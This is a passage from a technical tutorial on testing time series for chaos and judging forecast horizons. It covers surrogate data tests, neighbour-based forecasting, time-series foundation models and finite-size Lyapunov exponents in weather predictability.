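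More surrogates make the test better at detecting real structure. *Reconstructing dynamics of foodborne disease outbreaks in the US cattle market* gives a general rule of k/α − 1 surrogates for a one-sided test at level α, which rejects the null hypothesis if the record is among the k most extreme series. With k = 20 and α = 0.05, that is 399 surrogates. Theiler and colleagues mostly counted how many standard deviations the record's test statistic was from the surrogates' mean, which takes less computation. Schreiber and Schmitz advise against this because many test statistics are not normally distributed.

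The analyst must choose the statistic without looking at how well it separates this record from its surrogates. Trying several and reporting the best one invalidates the 5% figure, since five independent statistics would give a false rejection 23% of the time. Schreiber and Schmitz recommend forecast error as a general choice. They also use a measure of whether the series looks different when time runs backwards:

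mean of [x(t) − x(t − τ)]³

A linear Gaussian process has the same statistics forward and backward in time, while a series that rises slowly and falls quickly does not. A measure of this asymmetry is very reliable when the asymmetry exists, but many nonlinear systems produce little or none.

The slope of Rosenstein's curve can also be the test statistic if the analyst fixes the embedding dimension m, the delay and the fitting range in advance. If the surrogates' slopes are similar to the record's, the slope is not evidence of chaos.

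### What a rejection means

Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence against a linear Gaussian process with a one-to-one distortion, but it leaves many explanations besides chaos. Schreiber and Schmitz tested an electrical recording from inside the brain during an epileptic seizure. The recording had a lower forecast error than all 99 surrogates, so they rejected the null hypothesis at the 1% level. But the error was still more than half of the signal's standard deviation, so they considered chaos unlikely.

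Other alternatives to the null hypothesis are entirely random. In some economic models, a large change makes further large changes more likely but doesn't help predict their direction. Theiler and colleagues point out that these models are nonlinear, yet a nonlinear forecast of the next value is no more accurate than a linear one. A regular cycle with random disturbances also violates the null hypothesis, so the study of disease outbreaks in cattle used a different kind of surrogate, which Small and Tse designed for cyclic records.

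The way a quantity is measured can also cause a surrogate test to reject its null hypothesis. Sunspot numbers, for example, are roughly proportional to the square of a magnetic field's strength. Squaring is not one-to-one, because x and −x give the same value, and current surrogate methods can't distinguish its effect from nonlinear dynamics.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis is also inconclusive. Schreiber and Schmitz could not reject it for 1,560 monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a climate measure. They still thought the climate was probably nonlinear, and that one monthly series captured too little of its behaviour to show the nonlinearity.

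### False rejections

A Fourier transform treats the record as a loop in which the first reading follows the last. If the record has a trend, its ends differ and the loop contains a sudden jump. Waves of every frequency, with their phases aligned, are needed to reproduce that jump. Randomising the phases spreads the jump over the whole surrogate as fine jitter, which makes the surrogate harder to forecast than the record. The test may then reject the null hypothesis even when the record is linear noise.

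Schreiber and Schmitz measure the mismatch by

[x(1) − x(N)]² / Σ[x(t) − mean]²

In a strongly correlated linear series of 1,500 values, the mismatch between the two ends was only 0.45%, but the surrogate had visible jitter. Cutting the series to 1,350 values with almost equal ends reduced the mismatch to 0.00001% and removed the jitter. The slopes at the two ends should also match. An analyst who needs to keep every reading can use a slower method that reproduces the autocorrelation directly, without treating the record as a loop.

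Taking differences between readings removes a trend but can itself cause a false rejection of the null hypothesis. Schreiber and Schmitz generated a linear series x and converted it to e^(x/2), which has tall peaks and shallow troughs but still fits the null hypothesis. When they took differences over five steps, the test rejected the null hypothesis at the 1% level, because differencing turns the asymmetry between peaks and troughs into an asymmetry in time. The test also rejected it at that level for an otherwise linear series with a single large outside shock.

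Records with a very steady rhythm require extra caution. Theiler, Linsay and Rubin (1992) examine the limitations of surrogate tests on such data in *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*.

### The 0–1 test and other cross-checks

The *0–1 test* needs no embedding. The analyst picks a frequency c and calculates two running sums:

p(n) = Σ x(j) cos(cj)

q(n) = Σ x(j) sin(cj)

where j runs from 1 to n. For regular motion, the point (p, q) stays within a limited area for almost every c. For chaotic motion it wanders like a random walk, and its mean squared distance from earlier positions grows in proportion to the time between them. The test measures how closely the growth follows a straight line and takes the median over many values of c. A result near 0 indicates regular motion and a result near 1 indicates chaos.

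Random numbers also make the point wander, because adding up random terms produces a random walk. *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature* therefore applies the test only after ruling out data that are mostly random. Dense sampling can make a chaotic system look regular, because a smooth signal has almost no power at most values of c, and the point may wander too slowly for a short record to show it. The test also gives no growth rate, so it can't supply a forecast horizon.

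To screen for randomness, the same paper uses *permutation entropy*, which depends only on the order of neighbouring values. Three successive values can have six different orders. If pᵢ is the share of triples with order i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 6

In a series of independent random numbers, all six possible orders of three successive values are equally common, and the normalized permutation entropy H is 1. In the logistic map, three successive values never appear in decreasing order. A value is followed by a lower one only if it is above ¾, and that lower value is always below ¾, so the next value must be higher. The other five orders are not equally common, and H is 0.83.

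A low H does not prove determinism, however. In any smooth, densely sampled series, nearly all triples rise or fall steadily, so H approaches ln 2/ln 6, or 0.39, even for noise. *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature* addresses this by comparing the record's entropy with that of surrogates. It uses groups of eight successive values, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways. A record of 500 readings contains only 493 such groups, so most orders are missing whether or not the series is random, and the comparison may have little power.

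Kaplan and Glass, in *Coarse-grained embeddings of time series*, test for determinism more directly. They divide the reconstructed state space into small boxes. For each pass of the trajectory through a box, they draw an arrow of length 1 in the direction of motion. In a deterministic system, nearby states move in nearly the same direction, so the average of the arrows in a box has a length close to 1. For a random walk in two dimensions, this length averages about 0.64 for boxes with two passes and 0.22 for boxes with 16. They then compare the record with Gaussian noise that has a similar autocorrelation. The method requires densely sampled, continuous motion and doesn't work for maps such as the logistic map. In a short record, few boxes contain several passes unless the boxes are large, and in large boxes the arrows differ even if the system is deterministic.

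### Random shocks inside the dynamics

Many records are a mixture rather than purely chaotic or purely random. Theiler and colleagues describe measured fluctuations as a combination of chaos, other nonlinear behaviour, linear correlations, and noise from both the instrument and the system itself. Noise in the system itself, such as the effect of hard winters on an animal population, is called *dynamical noise*.

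The Lyapunov exponent is still well defined for such a system. It is the quantity that Ellner and colleagues estimate with LENNS, the growth rate of a very small difference between two runs that receive the same shocks. For a rule with one variable, x(t + 1) = f(x(t)) + shock, it is the long-run average of

ln|f′(x(t))|

along the path that the system actually takes, shocks included. If it is positive, the system is what Ellner and colleagues call a "noise amplifier", in which the effects of each shock grow. If it is negative, the system is a "noise muffler", in which they die away.

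The exponent calculated without the shocks can differ from the exponent with them, because the shocks affect which states the system visits. Suppose the rule has a slope of 0.5 near its resting state and 3 further away. Without shocks, the system settles at rest and λ is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If shocks keep it in the steeper region half the time, λ is (ln 0.5 + ln 3)/2, or 0.20. The shocks have made a stable system chaotic in this sense, and in other systems they can make a chaotic system stable.

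A negative exponent does not guarantee a long forecast horizon when the system receives shocks. The rule x' = 0.5x + shock has an exponent of −0.69, but the next shock is unpredictable. Even the best possible forecast therefore has an error of 87% of the series' standard deviation one step ahead and 97% two steps ahead. With a tolerance of half a standard deviation, the horizon is less than one step, however accurate the measurement. When the exponent is positive, future shocks limit the forecast in the same way as the one-step model errors in Gross's formula, except that improving the model doesn't remove the shocks.

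## Checking the horizon against real forecasts

The analyst can test a horizon calculated from an exponent by making forecasts and checking how long they stay accurate. The test needs readings that were not used to choose the delay, the embedding dimension or the fitting range. With 500 readings, the analyst might use the first 375 as a library of past states and hold back the last 125. For each held-back moment, the analyst finds similar states in the library, forecasts from what followed them, and compares the forecast with the readings that came next. A plot of the typical error against the lead time shows when the error reaches the tolerance.

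### Forecasting from past neighbours

In *Predicting Chaotic Time Series*, Farmer and Sidorowich (1987) combined this kind of forecast with delay embedding and tried it on the Mackey–Glass equation and two fluid experiments. In its simplest form, the forecast averages what followed every past vector within distance ε of the present one.

George Sugihara and Robert May turned such forecasts into a test for chaos in 1990, using records of measles, chickenpox and marine phytoplankton. May, in *Necessity and Chance*, describes the procedure:

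1. Build a library of delay vectors with m readings each.
2. For each vector to forecast from, find the m + 1 library vectors that surround it most closely. In two dimensions, these are the corners of a small triangle.
3. See where each of these vectors went T steps later, and average the results with exponentially larger weights for closer vectors.
4. Calculate the correlation ρ between the forecasts and the actual readings for each lead time T, and plot ρ against T.

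Suppose m = 2, the three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the readings that followed them were 10, 12 and 17. With weights of e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻³, the forecast is 11.1, which is closer to the nearest neighbour's 10 than to the plain average of 13.

If the forecasts vary as much as the readings do, a correlation of ρ between them corresponds to a typical error of √(2(1 − ρ)) standard deviations. A tolerance of half a standard deviation therefore requires ρ to be at least 0.875. May reports that the method predicted the next one or two values of the logistic map with ρ = 0.89, which implies an error of 0.47 standard deviations.

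The analyst has to keep information from the future out of the library. For measles, Sugihara and colleagues used one half of the record to forecast the other, and also tried using the whole record except the five years around each forecast. The results were similar, which suggests the system's rule had not drifted. But the second version draws on years after the forecast date, which is acceptable in a test for determinism but doesn't show how well anyone could have forecast at the time.

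### Why skill falls with lead time

Sugihara and May reasoned that chaos and added noise should produce differently shaped curves of forecast accuracy against lead time. Under chaos, a forecast from a close neighbour starts out accurate and gets worse as the two states separate. For a regular cycle with independent measurement errors, the forecast is equally accurate at every lead time, because the cycle stays predictable and each new measurement error is equally unpredictable.

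The logistic map has an exact curve. If the starting angle has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the correlation after n steps is

ρ(n) = exp(−(2ⁿ⁺¹s)²/2)

The table uses s = 0.01, which makes the starting error 2% of the map's standard deviation. It also shows a cycle with four times the variance of the noise, and correlated noise in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus a random shock.

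| Steps ahead | Logistic map | Cycle plus independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Measles records gave both kinds of curve. For England and Wales from 1948 to 1966, skill hardly fell with lead time, and the forecasts were no better than those of a linear method. For Birmingham alone, skill fell as it would under chaos, and short-term forecasts were much better than the best linear ones. London was in between. May attributes this to the national total averaging out the irregular epidemics of individual cities, which leaves a yearly and a roughly two-yearly cycle plus noise. A test on a total can therefore miss chaos in the series that make it up.

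The main objection, shown in the last column of the table, is that forecast skill also falls with lead time when the data are correlated noise rather than chaos, and May acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in short records.

Tsonis and Elsner (1992), in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, proposed looking at how the error grows instead of only whether it grows. In the logistic map, 1 − ρ quadruples at each step until the error saturates, because the error doubles and 1 − ρ is proportional to its square. In the correlated noise, 1 − ρ rises from 0.20 to 0.36 and then more and more slowly. Seeing this difference requires several steps between the first error and saturation, but a noisy record may have only two or three.

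Another check is to forecast the change from one reading to the next instead of the reading itself. For the correlated noise above, the one-step correlation then falls from 0.80 to 0.32, because most of each change is a new shock. For the logistic map, it stays above 0.99. *Nonlinear forecasting of the generalised Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation* (2015) recommends this check for chaos in many dimensions, where the ordinary skill curve looks like that of a random process.

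The choice of m also affects the curve. *Detecting chaos in hurricane intensity* (2021) used ten readings half an hour apart and found that skill fell quickly for all four measures of a storm's strength. With fewer readings, the curve jumped up and down instead. The paper also warns that high-dimensional chaos would look like random variability even in noise-free data.

### Forecasts to beat

A small forecast error is impressive only if simpler methods do worse. Three such methods are repeating the latest reading (*persistence*), always forecasting the long-run mean, and using a linear model, which forecasts a weighted sum of past readings. If r is the autocorrelation at the chosen lead time, the typical errors, in standard deviations of the series, are √(2(1 − r)) for persistence, 1 for the mean and √(1 − r²) for the best linear forecast from one reading.

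| Autocorrelation r at the lead time | Persistence | Long-run mean | Linear, one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

In a densely sampled record, the error of a persistence forecast stays within half a standard deviation while the autocorrelation r is above 0.875. A forecast horizon that ends before r falls to 0.875 is therefore no improvement on persistence. Once the autocorrelation has faded, persistence becomes the worst of the three.

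The linear model is usually the hardest of these comparisons to beat, and it should use several past readings. It can continue a regular oscillation indefinitely, so a neighbour forecast that only follows a rhythm will not outperform it. If the neighbour forecast is more accurate at short lead times, the record contains nonlinear structure that is useful for forecasting. This is direct evidence for the method, though it doesn't prove chaos.

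Beyond the horizon, a forecast copied from one neighbour is off by about 1.41 standard deviations. Averaging k neighbours reduces this to √(1 + 1/k), or 1.12 for four neighbours. A forecaster can therefore reduce errors at long lead times by moving the forecast gradually towards the mean.

### Forecasting with fewer readings than an embedding needs

Garland and the computer scientist Elizabeth Bradley tested how few readings a forecast needs by comparing forecasts from two lagged readings with forecasts from m readings, where m came from the false-neighbour test. Both methods copied what followed the single nearest neighbour. On a well-known laser record, the error using all m readings was 8.5 times smaller than that of persistence and 6.5 times smaller than that of a linear model. With a suitable delay, forecasts from two readings were almost as accurate.

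They then ran larger tests on the Lorenz-96 model, a ring of identical equations that imitates the atmosphere along a circle of latitude. With 22 equations, its attractor has a dimension of at most about 3, and with 47 equations about 19. The full embeddings used 8 and 10 readings, respectively. Each score below is a method's error at its best delay, divided by the error of persistence over the same lead time, so scores are comparable only within a row.

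| System | Steps ahead | Two readings | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, 22 equations | 1 | 0.073 | 0.137 |
| | 10 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| | 100 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Lorenz-96, 47 equations | 1 | 0.115 | 0.325 |
| | 10 | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| | 100 | 0.068 | 0.075 |

For the smaller system, forecasts using two readings were more accurate than the alternatives at one step but much less accurate at 100 steps. False neighbours would cause this pattern. Here, their paths have hardly separated from the system's actual path after one step, so copying one adds little error, but after ten steps they have moved apart.

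The larger system is a less meaningful test of a "full" embedding. An attractor of dimension 19 would need more than 38 readings to satisfy the embedding theorem, so the false-neighbour test's m = 10 was far too small. Garland and Bradley in effect compared two incomplete reconstructions, and the smaller one forecast better or about as well at every lead time.

Garland and Bradley suggest that using fewer readings in each delay vector also limits the effect of noise, because each bad reading spoils m vectors. Garland adds in a thesis that two readings of a noisy, finite record often contain as much information about the near future as a full embedding does. A practical weakness of these tests is that the best delays were picked after the forecast errors were known. With the standard delay from mutual information, the one-step scores for the larger system were close to 1, no better than persistence.

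### Theorems on prediction with self-intersections

In theory, forecasts can also work with fewer readings, but two readings of Lorenz-96 don't meet the conditions. The embedding theorem requires m > 2D so that the reconstructed attractor never crosses itself. In 1998, Schroer, Sauer, Ott and Yorke conjectured that m > D is enough to forecast from almost every state.

A figure of eight drawn on paper shows why. The loop has D = 1 and the paper has m = 2, so the embedding condition fails, and nobody can tell which branch the system will follow from the crossing point. Everywhere else, the next position is clear. In general, the crossings have a dimension of about 2D − m. When m is greater than D, this is less than D, so the system almost never lands on a crossing.

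In *On the Shroer-Sauer-Ott-Yorke predictability conjecture for time-delay embeddings* (2021), Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak proved the conjecture for ergodic systems, in which one long trajectory spends the right share of its time in each part of the attractor. They also constructed a smooth, non-ergodic system for which the original conjecture is false. In *Prediction of dynamical systems from time-delayed measurements with self-intersections* (2022), they extended the proof to rules that cannot be run backwards, such as the logistic map, and to non-ergodic systems. For these, they used a slightly different definition of dimension.

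A real record never supplies exact matches, so forecasts near a crossing can fail too. Take all the states whose delay vectors lie within ε of the present one, and let σ be the spread of what follows them. If σ stays large, the neighbours disagree about the future. Schroer and colleagues conjectured that, for m between D and 2D, the share of states with σ above any small fixed level shrinks in proportion to

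ε^(m − D)

Barański and colleagues used the attractor's box-counting dimension to prove that the share shrinks nearly this fast or faster. For m above 2D, no such states remain once ε is small enough.

For the Lorenz attractor, with D = 2.06, halving ε roughly halves the upper bound on the share of bad states when m = 3, and quarters it when m = 4. Neighbour distances shrink like N^(−1/D), so ten times as much data cuts the bound for m = 3 to about a third of its value. This makes m = 3 a reasonable choice for forecasting the Lorenz system.

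Later work has refined these bounds. *Predicting dynamical systems with too few time-delay measurements* (2024) points out that the 1998 conjecture left several details open to interpretation. *On the regularity of time-delayed embeddings with self-intersections* (2025) bounds the forecast error at almost every state, not just the share of states with a large error. All these bounds contain unknown constants, so they still can't be used to calculate how long a particular record must be.

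### Choosing m by forecast error

The analyst can also choose m by trying several values and keeping the one with the smallest forecast error. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis (2018), in *State Space Reconstruction for Multivariate Time Series Prediction*, compared this with the false-neighbour test. They used both variables of the Ikeda map, so one reading of each variable gives the complete state. The false-neighbour test found this answer in all 100 series they generated at each length. Forecast error usually favoured two readings of each, and the resulting forecasts were better:

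| Readings | Error with false-neighbour choice | Error with forecast-error choice |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.051 | 0.032 |
| 2,048 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 8,192 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

More readings helped here, whereas fewer worked better in Garland and Bradley's one-step tests, which used a different predictor. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis fitted a small linear model to each group of neighbours, and the earlier readings probably helped that model follow the curvature of the map's rule. Garland and Bradley copied a single neighbour, and with that method extra readings mostly make a close match harder to find. The best m for forecasting therefore depends on the predictor, the lead time and the record.

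Cao's method, like the false-neighbour test, estimates only the smallest sufficient m. That makes it a better starting point than forecast error for estimating an exponent, but it doesn't show whether the benefit of adding another reading outweighs the extra noise and more distant neighbours. Forecast error measures this trade-off directly, but only for one predictor at one lead time.

If Cao's method indicates m = 5 and forecasts at the lead time of interest are also best near m = 5, the forecasts independently support that embedding dimension. If forecasts are instead best at m = 1 or 2 at every lead time, the record is probably too short or noisy for the additional delayed values to improve them, and the exponent estimated with m = 5 deserves less trust.

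Choosing m this way uses up data. May treats m and the delay as adjustable and keeps the values with the highest correlation. If that correlation comes from the same forecasts used to choose the values, it makes the method look better than it is. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis avoided this problem by splitting each series in two stages. With 500 readings, their proportions give 281 for the library, 94 for choosing m and 125 for the final test.

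### How well the exponent predicts the measured horizon

For a forecast copied from a past neighbour, the starting error is mostly the distance to that neighbour, which is about N^(−1/D) of the attractor's width. In Lyapunov times, the horizon formula becomes

λT ≈ ln(Δ/width) + (ln N)/D

How many Lyapunov times a forecast lasts depends on the attractor's dimension and the amount of data, and the exponent sets the length of each Lyapunov time. For the Lorenz attractor, with a tolerance of a tenth of its width, forecasts last about 0.5 Lyapunov times with 300 vectors, 1.6 with 3,000 and 2.7 with 30,000. On an attractor of dimension 6, ten times more data adds less than 0.4 Lyapunov times. Two systems with the same exponent can therefore have very different forecast horizons. The 36 Lyapunov times that Schötz and Boers reached required noise-free data on every variable.

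In 2023, William Gilpin tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 simulated chaotic systems, the largest such comparison at the time. The best general-purpose machine-learning methods stayed accurate for up to about two dozen Lyapunov times. In that range, a system's Lyapunov exponent was no longer a good guide to how well these methods forecast it. When training data was limited, methods with some built-in physics still did better.

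The natural check for a single record is to take the error at a short lead time as δ and calculate when it should reach the tolerance. Suppose the one-step error is 5% of the standard deviation, the tolerance is 50% and λ is 0.1 per step. The error should then reach the tolerance after another (ln 10)/0.1 ≈ 23 steps. If the held-back forecasts typically fail after 12 steps, the predictor may be adding errors of its own, or noise may have made the estimate of λ too low. If they stay within the tolerance for 60 steps, much of the motion may be a regular oscillation that a linear model could also predict.

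When each forecast copies one neighbour, its errors are the same kind of separations that Rosenstein's method uses, so this comparison is not fully independent. Agreement then mainly shows that the held-back part of the series behaves like the library. A different predictor, such as a locally fitted linear model, provides a stronger check.

The measured horizon is also uncertain. Forecasts that start one step apart fail for nearly the same reasons, so 125 held-back readings and a horizon of ten steps provide only about a dozen separate trials. The median and range of the valid prediction times show this uncertainty better than a single average.

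### Context parroting

Much recent work uses *time-series foundation models*, large networks that train on many different series and then forecast a new one without further training. The stretch of the new series that the model receives is its *context*. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, compared several of these models with a method that only copies:

1. Take the last few readings of the context.
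2. Find the earlier stretch that matches them best, excluding the most recent ones.
3. Copy whatever followed that stretch, and start again from the same place if the copy runs out.

This is a nearest-neighbour forecast in a delay embedding. It keeps following the same neighbour, whereas most classical versions choose a new one at each step.

The test used the same 135 systems as Gilpin's earlier study, sampled 30 times per Lyapunov time. Each method received 512 readings of one variable, or 17 Lyapunov times, and forecast the next ten Lyapunov times. Parroting had smaller errors than all the foundation models and reproduced the shape of the attractor better. It used about a millionth of the computation that the model Chronos needed.

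Forecasts from several of the models lost their oscillations and settled on the mean. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this failure in at least two of them, TimesFM and Time-MoE, to training on squared error. Chronos, the best forecaster among the transformer models, often copies from its context too.

Settling on the mean is a failure only for some purposes. Beyond the horizon, it gives the smallest possible squared error. But the main score in this comparison, sMAPE, averages

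200 × |actual − forecast| / (|actual| + |forecast|)

Zhang and Gilpin shifted every series to a mean of zero, so forecasting the mean scores 200, the worst possible value, whatever happens next. The score therefore penalises cautious forecasts heavily. Parroting also came first on squared and absolute error, so its first place doesn't depend on using this score, but the size of its lead might.

Results were more mixed on data from fluid flow, heartbeats, electronic circuits and coupled oscillators. Over 50 steps, parroting had the lowest average absolute error on the circuits (0.083, against 0.111 for the next best model) and on heartbeats (0.624, against 0.684). Two foundation models were slightly better than parroting on the fluid flow. Rankings by valid prediction time were similar.

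Zhang and Gilpin also confirmed the dependence on dimension. The one-step error fell with context length L roughly as L^(−1/D), so halving the error on a two-dimensional attractor takes four times as much context. Parroting kept improving as the context grew, while Chronos could use no more than 512 readings. Chronos was better with short contexts, and Zhang and Gilpin link this to its ability to continue a local trend.

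### Models pretrained on chaotic systems

Other models are trained specifically on chaotic systems. Panda is a transformer trained on about 20,000 artificially generated systems. DynaMix is a much smaller recurrent network, with around 10,000 parameters, trained on about 600,000 trajectories from 34 systems.

Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified DynaMix step by step to see what it needs. What remained was close to a neighbour forecast:

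next state = c′ + α(z − c)

Here z is the present state, c is the nearest state in the context, and c′ is the state that followed c. With α = 0, the forecast jumps onto the past trajectory, which is parroting. With α = 1, it stays at a constant distance from the past trajectory. With α above 1, small differences between the forecast and the past trajectory grow.

A parroted forecast, which copies earlier stretches of the series, eventually repeats itself, so it can't be chaotic in the long run. Zhang and Gilpin reply that a copied stretch can still show a positive Lyapunov exponent over a finite time. This dispute matters to anyone who wants to run the model for a long time and collect statistics, but it hardly matters for a forecast that ends at the horizon.

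How the analyst fits α matters for the same reason. On 54 systems with contexts of 2,000 readings, fitting α to one-step forecasts mostly gave values below 1, although the true systems were chaotic. Fitting it to the long-run shape of the attractor gave a median of about 1.01. Hemmer and colleagues estimated exponents from the generated series with Rosenstein's method. These estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true exponents after the long-run fit but only 0.18 after the one-step fit, so a model with excellent short forecasts can have the wrong exponent.

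In *ChaosNexus*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained another model on Panda's collection of systems and tested it on about 9,300 others. They report better long-run statistics than earlier models achieved, but only competitive accuracy on individual forecasts.

A pretrained model is worth trying on a single short record because it was trained on data from other systems. It should be tested on the same held-back data as persistence, a linear model and parroting. If it doesn't forecast better than parroting, its size and training gave no advantage on that record.

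### Point forecasts, ensembles and long-run statistics

A point forecast, which is a single value, is most useful while its error is well below the tolerance. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states or from different past neighbours, and its spread indicates how uncertain the outcome is from the current state. Long-run statistics, such as the mean and the frequency of extreme values, don't depend on the current state.

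The simplest ensemble from a single record takes what followed each of the k nearest past vectors. In *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?*, Lim, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate method that needs no training. It starts many copies near the present state and moves each by a weighted blend of past transitions. They caution that the resulting spread is not guaranteed to match the true range of outcomes, and they recommend the method for systems of low to moderate dimension that the data cover well.

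An ensemble needs its own test on held-back data. With nine members that represent the uncertainty correctly, the actual reading should fall outside their range two times in ten. If it falls outside much more often, the ensemble is too narrow. Once the spread is as wide as the record's normal variation, the ensemble contains no more information than the long-run statistics.

The table applies these rules to the possible results of the earlier checks. The last row applies whenever the record is too short, even if the estimated exponent looks clear.

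| Result of the checks | Point forecasts | Ensembles | Long-run statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear exponent and useful horizon | Yes, up to the horizon measured on held-back data | Yes, until the spread matches the record's normal variation | Yes, for all later times |
| Horizon shorter than one sampling step | No; sample faster or measure more precisely first | Only if the one-step spread is reliably narrower than normal variation | Yes, as the main product |
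| No evidence of determinism | Only from a linear model or persistence that beats the mean; quote no horizon from λ | Yes, using the past errors of that simple model | Yes |
| Too little data | No, except persistence as a stopgap labelled as untested | No, because too few past cases exist to check the spread | Provisionally, with wide ranges, because the record may have missed part of the attractor |

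## Weather, where small errors grow faster than large ones

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that there may be a limit beyond which better measurements cannot extend a weather forecast. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts that last seconds to weather systems thousands of kilometres wide, and errors in the small motions grow much faster than errors in the large ones. Two nearly identical states would then become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Under the logarithmic formula, by contrast, every tenfold improvement in the starting measurement lengthens a forecast by the same amount, so accurate enough instruments could extend the horizon to any length.

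### A sum that stays finite

Suppose a forecaster knows all motions above a certain size perfectly and nothing about smaller ones. The error spreads to motions twice as large, then twice as large again, until it reaches the largest. Each step takes roughly as long as a swirl, or *eddy*, of that size takes to turn over. In the standard theory of turbulence, published by Andrey Kolmogorov in 1941, the turnover time is proportional to the eddy's size to the power 2/3, so an eddy half as large turns over in 2^(−2/3), or 63%, of the time.

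If the last step, at the largest scale, takes a time T₀, the horizon is

T = T₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = T₀/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T₀

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, credit this form of the argument to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly. The table shows the calculation for a largest scale of 4,000 km and a T₀ of four days, both chosen for illustration.

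| Scale at which the error starts | Time this scale adds (days) | Horizon (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 km | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 km | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| 500 km | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| 250 km | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| 125 km | 0.4 | 10.1 |
| 8 km | 0.06 | 10.7 |
| Infinitely small | 0 | 10.8 |

Observing all scales down to 500 km more than doubles the forecast horizon, but also observing every smaller scale, down to individual molecules, adds only 1.7 days. The logarithmic formula corresponds to a ratio of 1 instead of 0.63, so each halving of the error adds the same time as the one before, and the horizon grows without limit.

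Lorenz calculated the horizons with a model of how error energy spreads between scales. Motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest motions for a few weeks. His result holds only if the energy of the motion does not fall off too steeply towards small scales, and much of the later argument about it concerns that condition.

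### A growth rate for each size of error

A single exponent can't describe error growth in such a system. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996), in *Predictability in the large*, replaced it with the *finite-size Lyapunov exponent*, which gives a separate growth rate for each size of error. In the version that Valadão and colleagues use, the analyst starts many pairs of runs a distance δ apart and measures the average time ⟨τ(δ)⟩ until the distance first reaches rδ, where r is a modest factor such as 2. Then

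λ(δ) = ln r / ⟨τ(δ)⟩

If wind errors of 1 m/s take half a day on average to reach 2 m/s, then λ(1 m/s) is (ln 2)/0.5, or 1.4 per day. If errors of 2 m/s take two days to reach 4 m/s, λ(2 m/s) is only 0.35 per day.

For very small errors, λ(δ) equals the ordinary exponent λ. In a system with one characteristic scale, like Lorenz's three equations, λ(δ) keeps that value until the error approaches the size of the attractor, which is why the logarithmic formula worked so well in Schötz and Boers's tests. For larger errors, λ(δ) can also depend on how the analyst measures distance, whereas λ does not.

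The horizon now comes from adding up the time the error spends at each size:

T = ∫ dx / (x λ(x)), from x = δ to x = Δ

If λ(x) is constant, this is the logarithmic formula again. In turbulence, Aurell and colleagues found that λ(x) falls as the inverse square of the error. Writing λ(x) = A/x² gives

T = (Δ² − δ²)/(2A)

As δ shrinks to zero, T approaches a finite limit, Δ²/(2A). The next table gives errors as a share of the tolerance and sets A to 0.05 per day. The last column uses the logarithmic formula with a constant rate of 0.092 per day, which gives the same horizon in the first row.

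| Initial error | Time to double (turbulence) | Horizon (turbulence) | Horizon (constant rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 days | 7.5 days | 7.5 days |
| 0.1 | 7 hours | 9.9 days | 25 days |
| 0.01 | 4 minutes | 10.0 days | 50 days |

Under the inverse-square law, an initial error δ grows to √(δ² + 2At) after a time t, so it eventually grows as the square root of time, as in a random walk. Somebody who saw only the errors could not tell this deterministic fluid from a random process. Lorenz opened his 1969 paper with the same claim, that some deterministic fluids are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

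The atmosphere has an ordinary Lyapunov exponent, but it is not useful for weather forecasting. Valadão and colleagues consider a wind of 10 m/s and turbulence a kilometre across, for which the Reynolds number (the strength of the flow relative to viscosity) is about a billion. The largest of these eddies turn over in 100 seconds. The smallest turn over faster by a factor of the square root of the Reynolds number, in about three milliseconds, which is roughly the Lyapunov time. Forecasts last far longer than this because errors at the smallest scale soon saturate, after which the total error grows more slowly. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* describes error growth as a sequence of exponentials with varying rates.

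Valadão and colleagues checked the two regimes in a *shell model*, a simplified model of turbulence with one variable for each scale of motion. The growth rate was constant for tiny errors and fell as 1/δ² for larger ones, and changing the viscosity did not affect the 1/δ² part of the curve. They also ran two copies from the same state, adding independent random thermal noise to each, like that produced by molecules in real air. The copies still separated, and once the difference had outgrown the thermal noise, it grew at the same rates as before. In this model, the forecast horizon would therefore be finite even if the starting state were measured perfectly.

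They also tested the popular idea that a butterfly's wingbeat can alter distant weather, by disturbing the model at a scale below its smallest eddies. Viscosity shrank the disturbance at first, by several orders of magnitude in some runs, before it began to grow. A wingbeat could therefore alter distant weather in principle, but its effect may be no larger than the random motion of molecules by the time it starts to grow.

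### Where the two weeks came from

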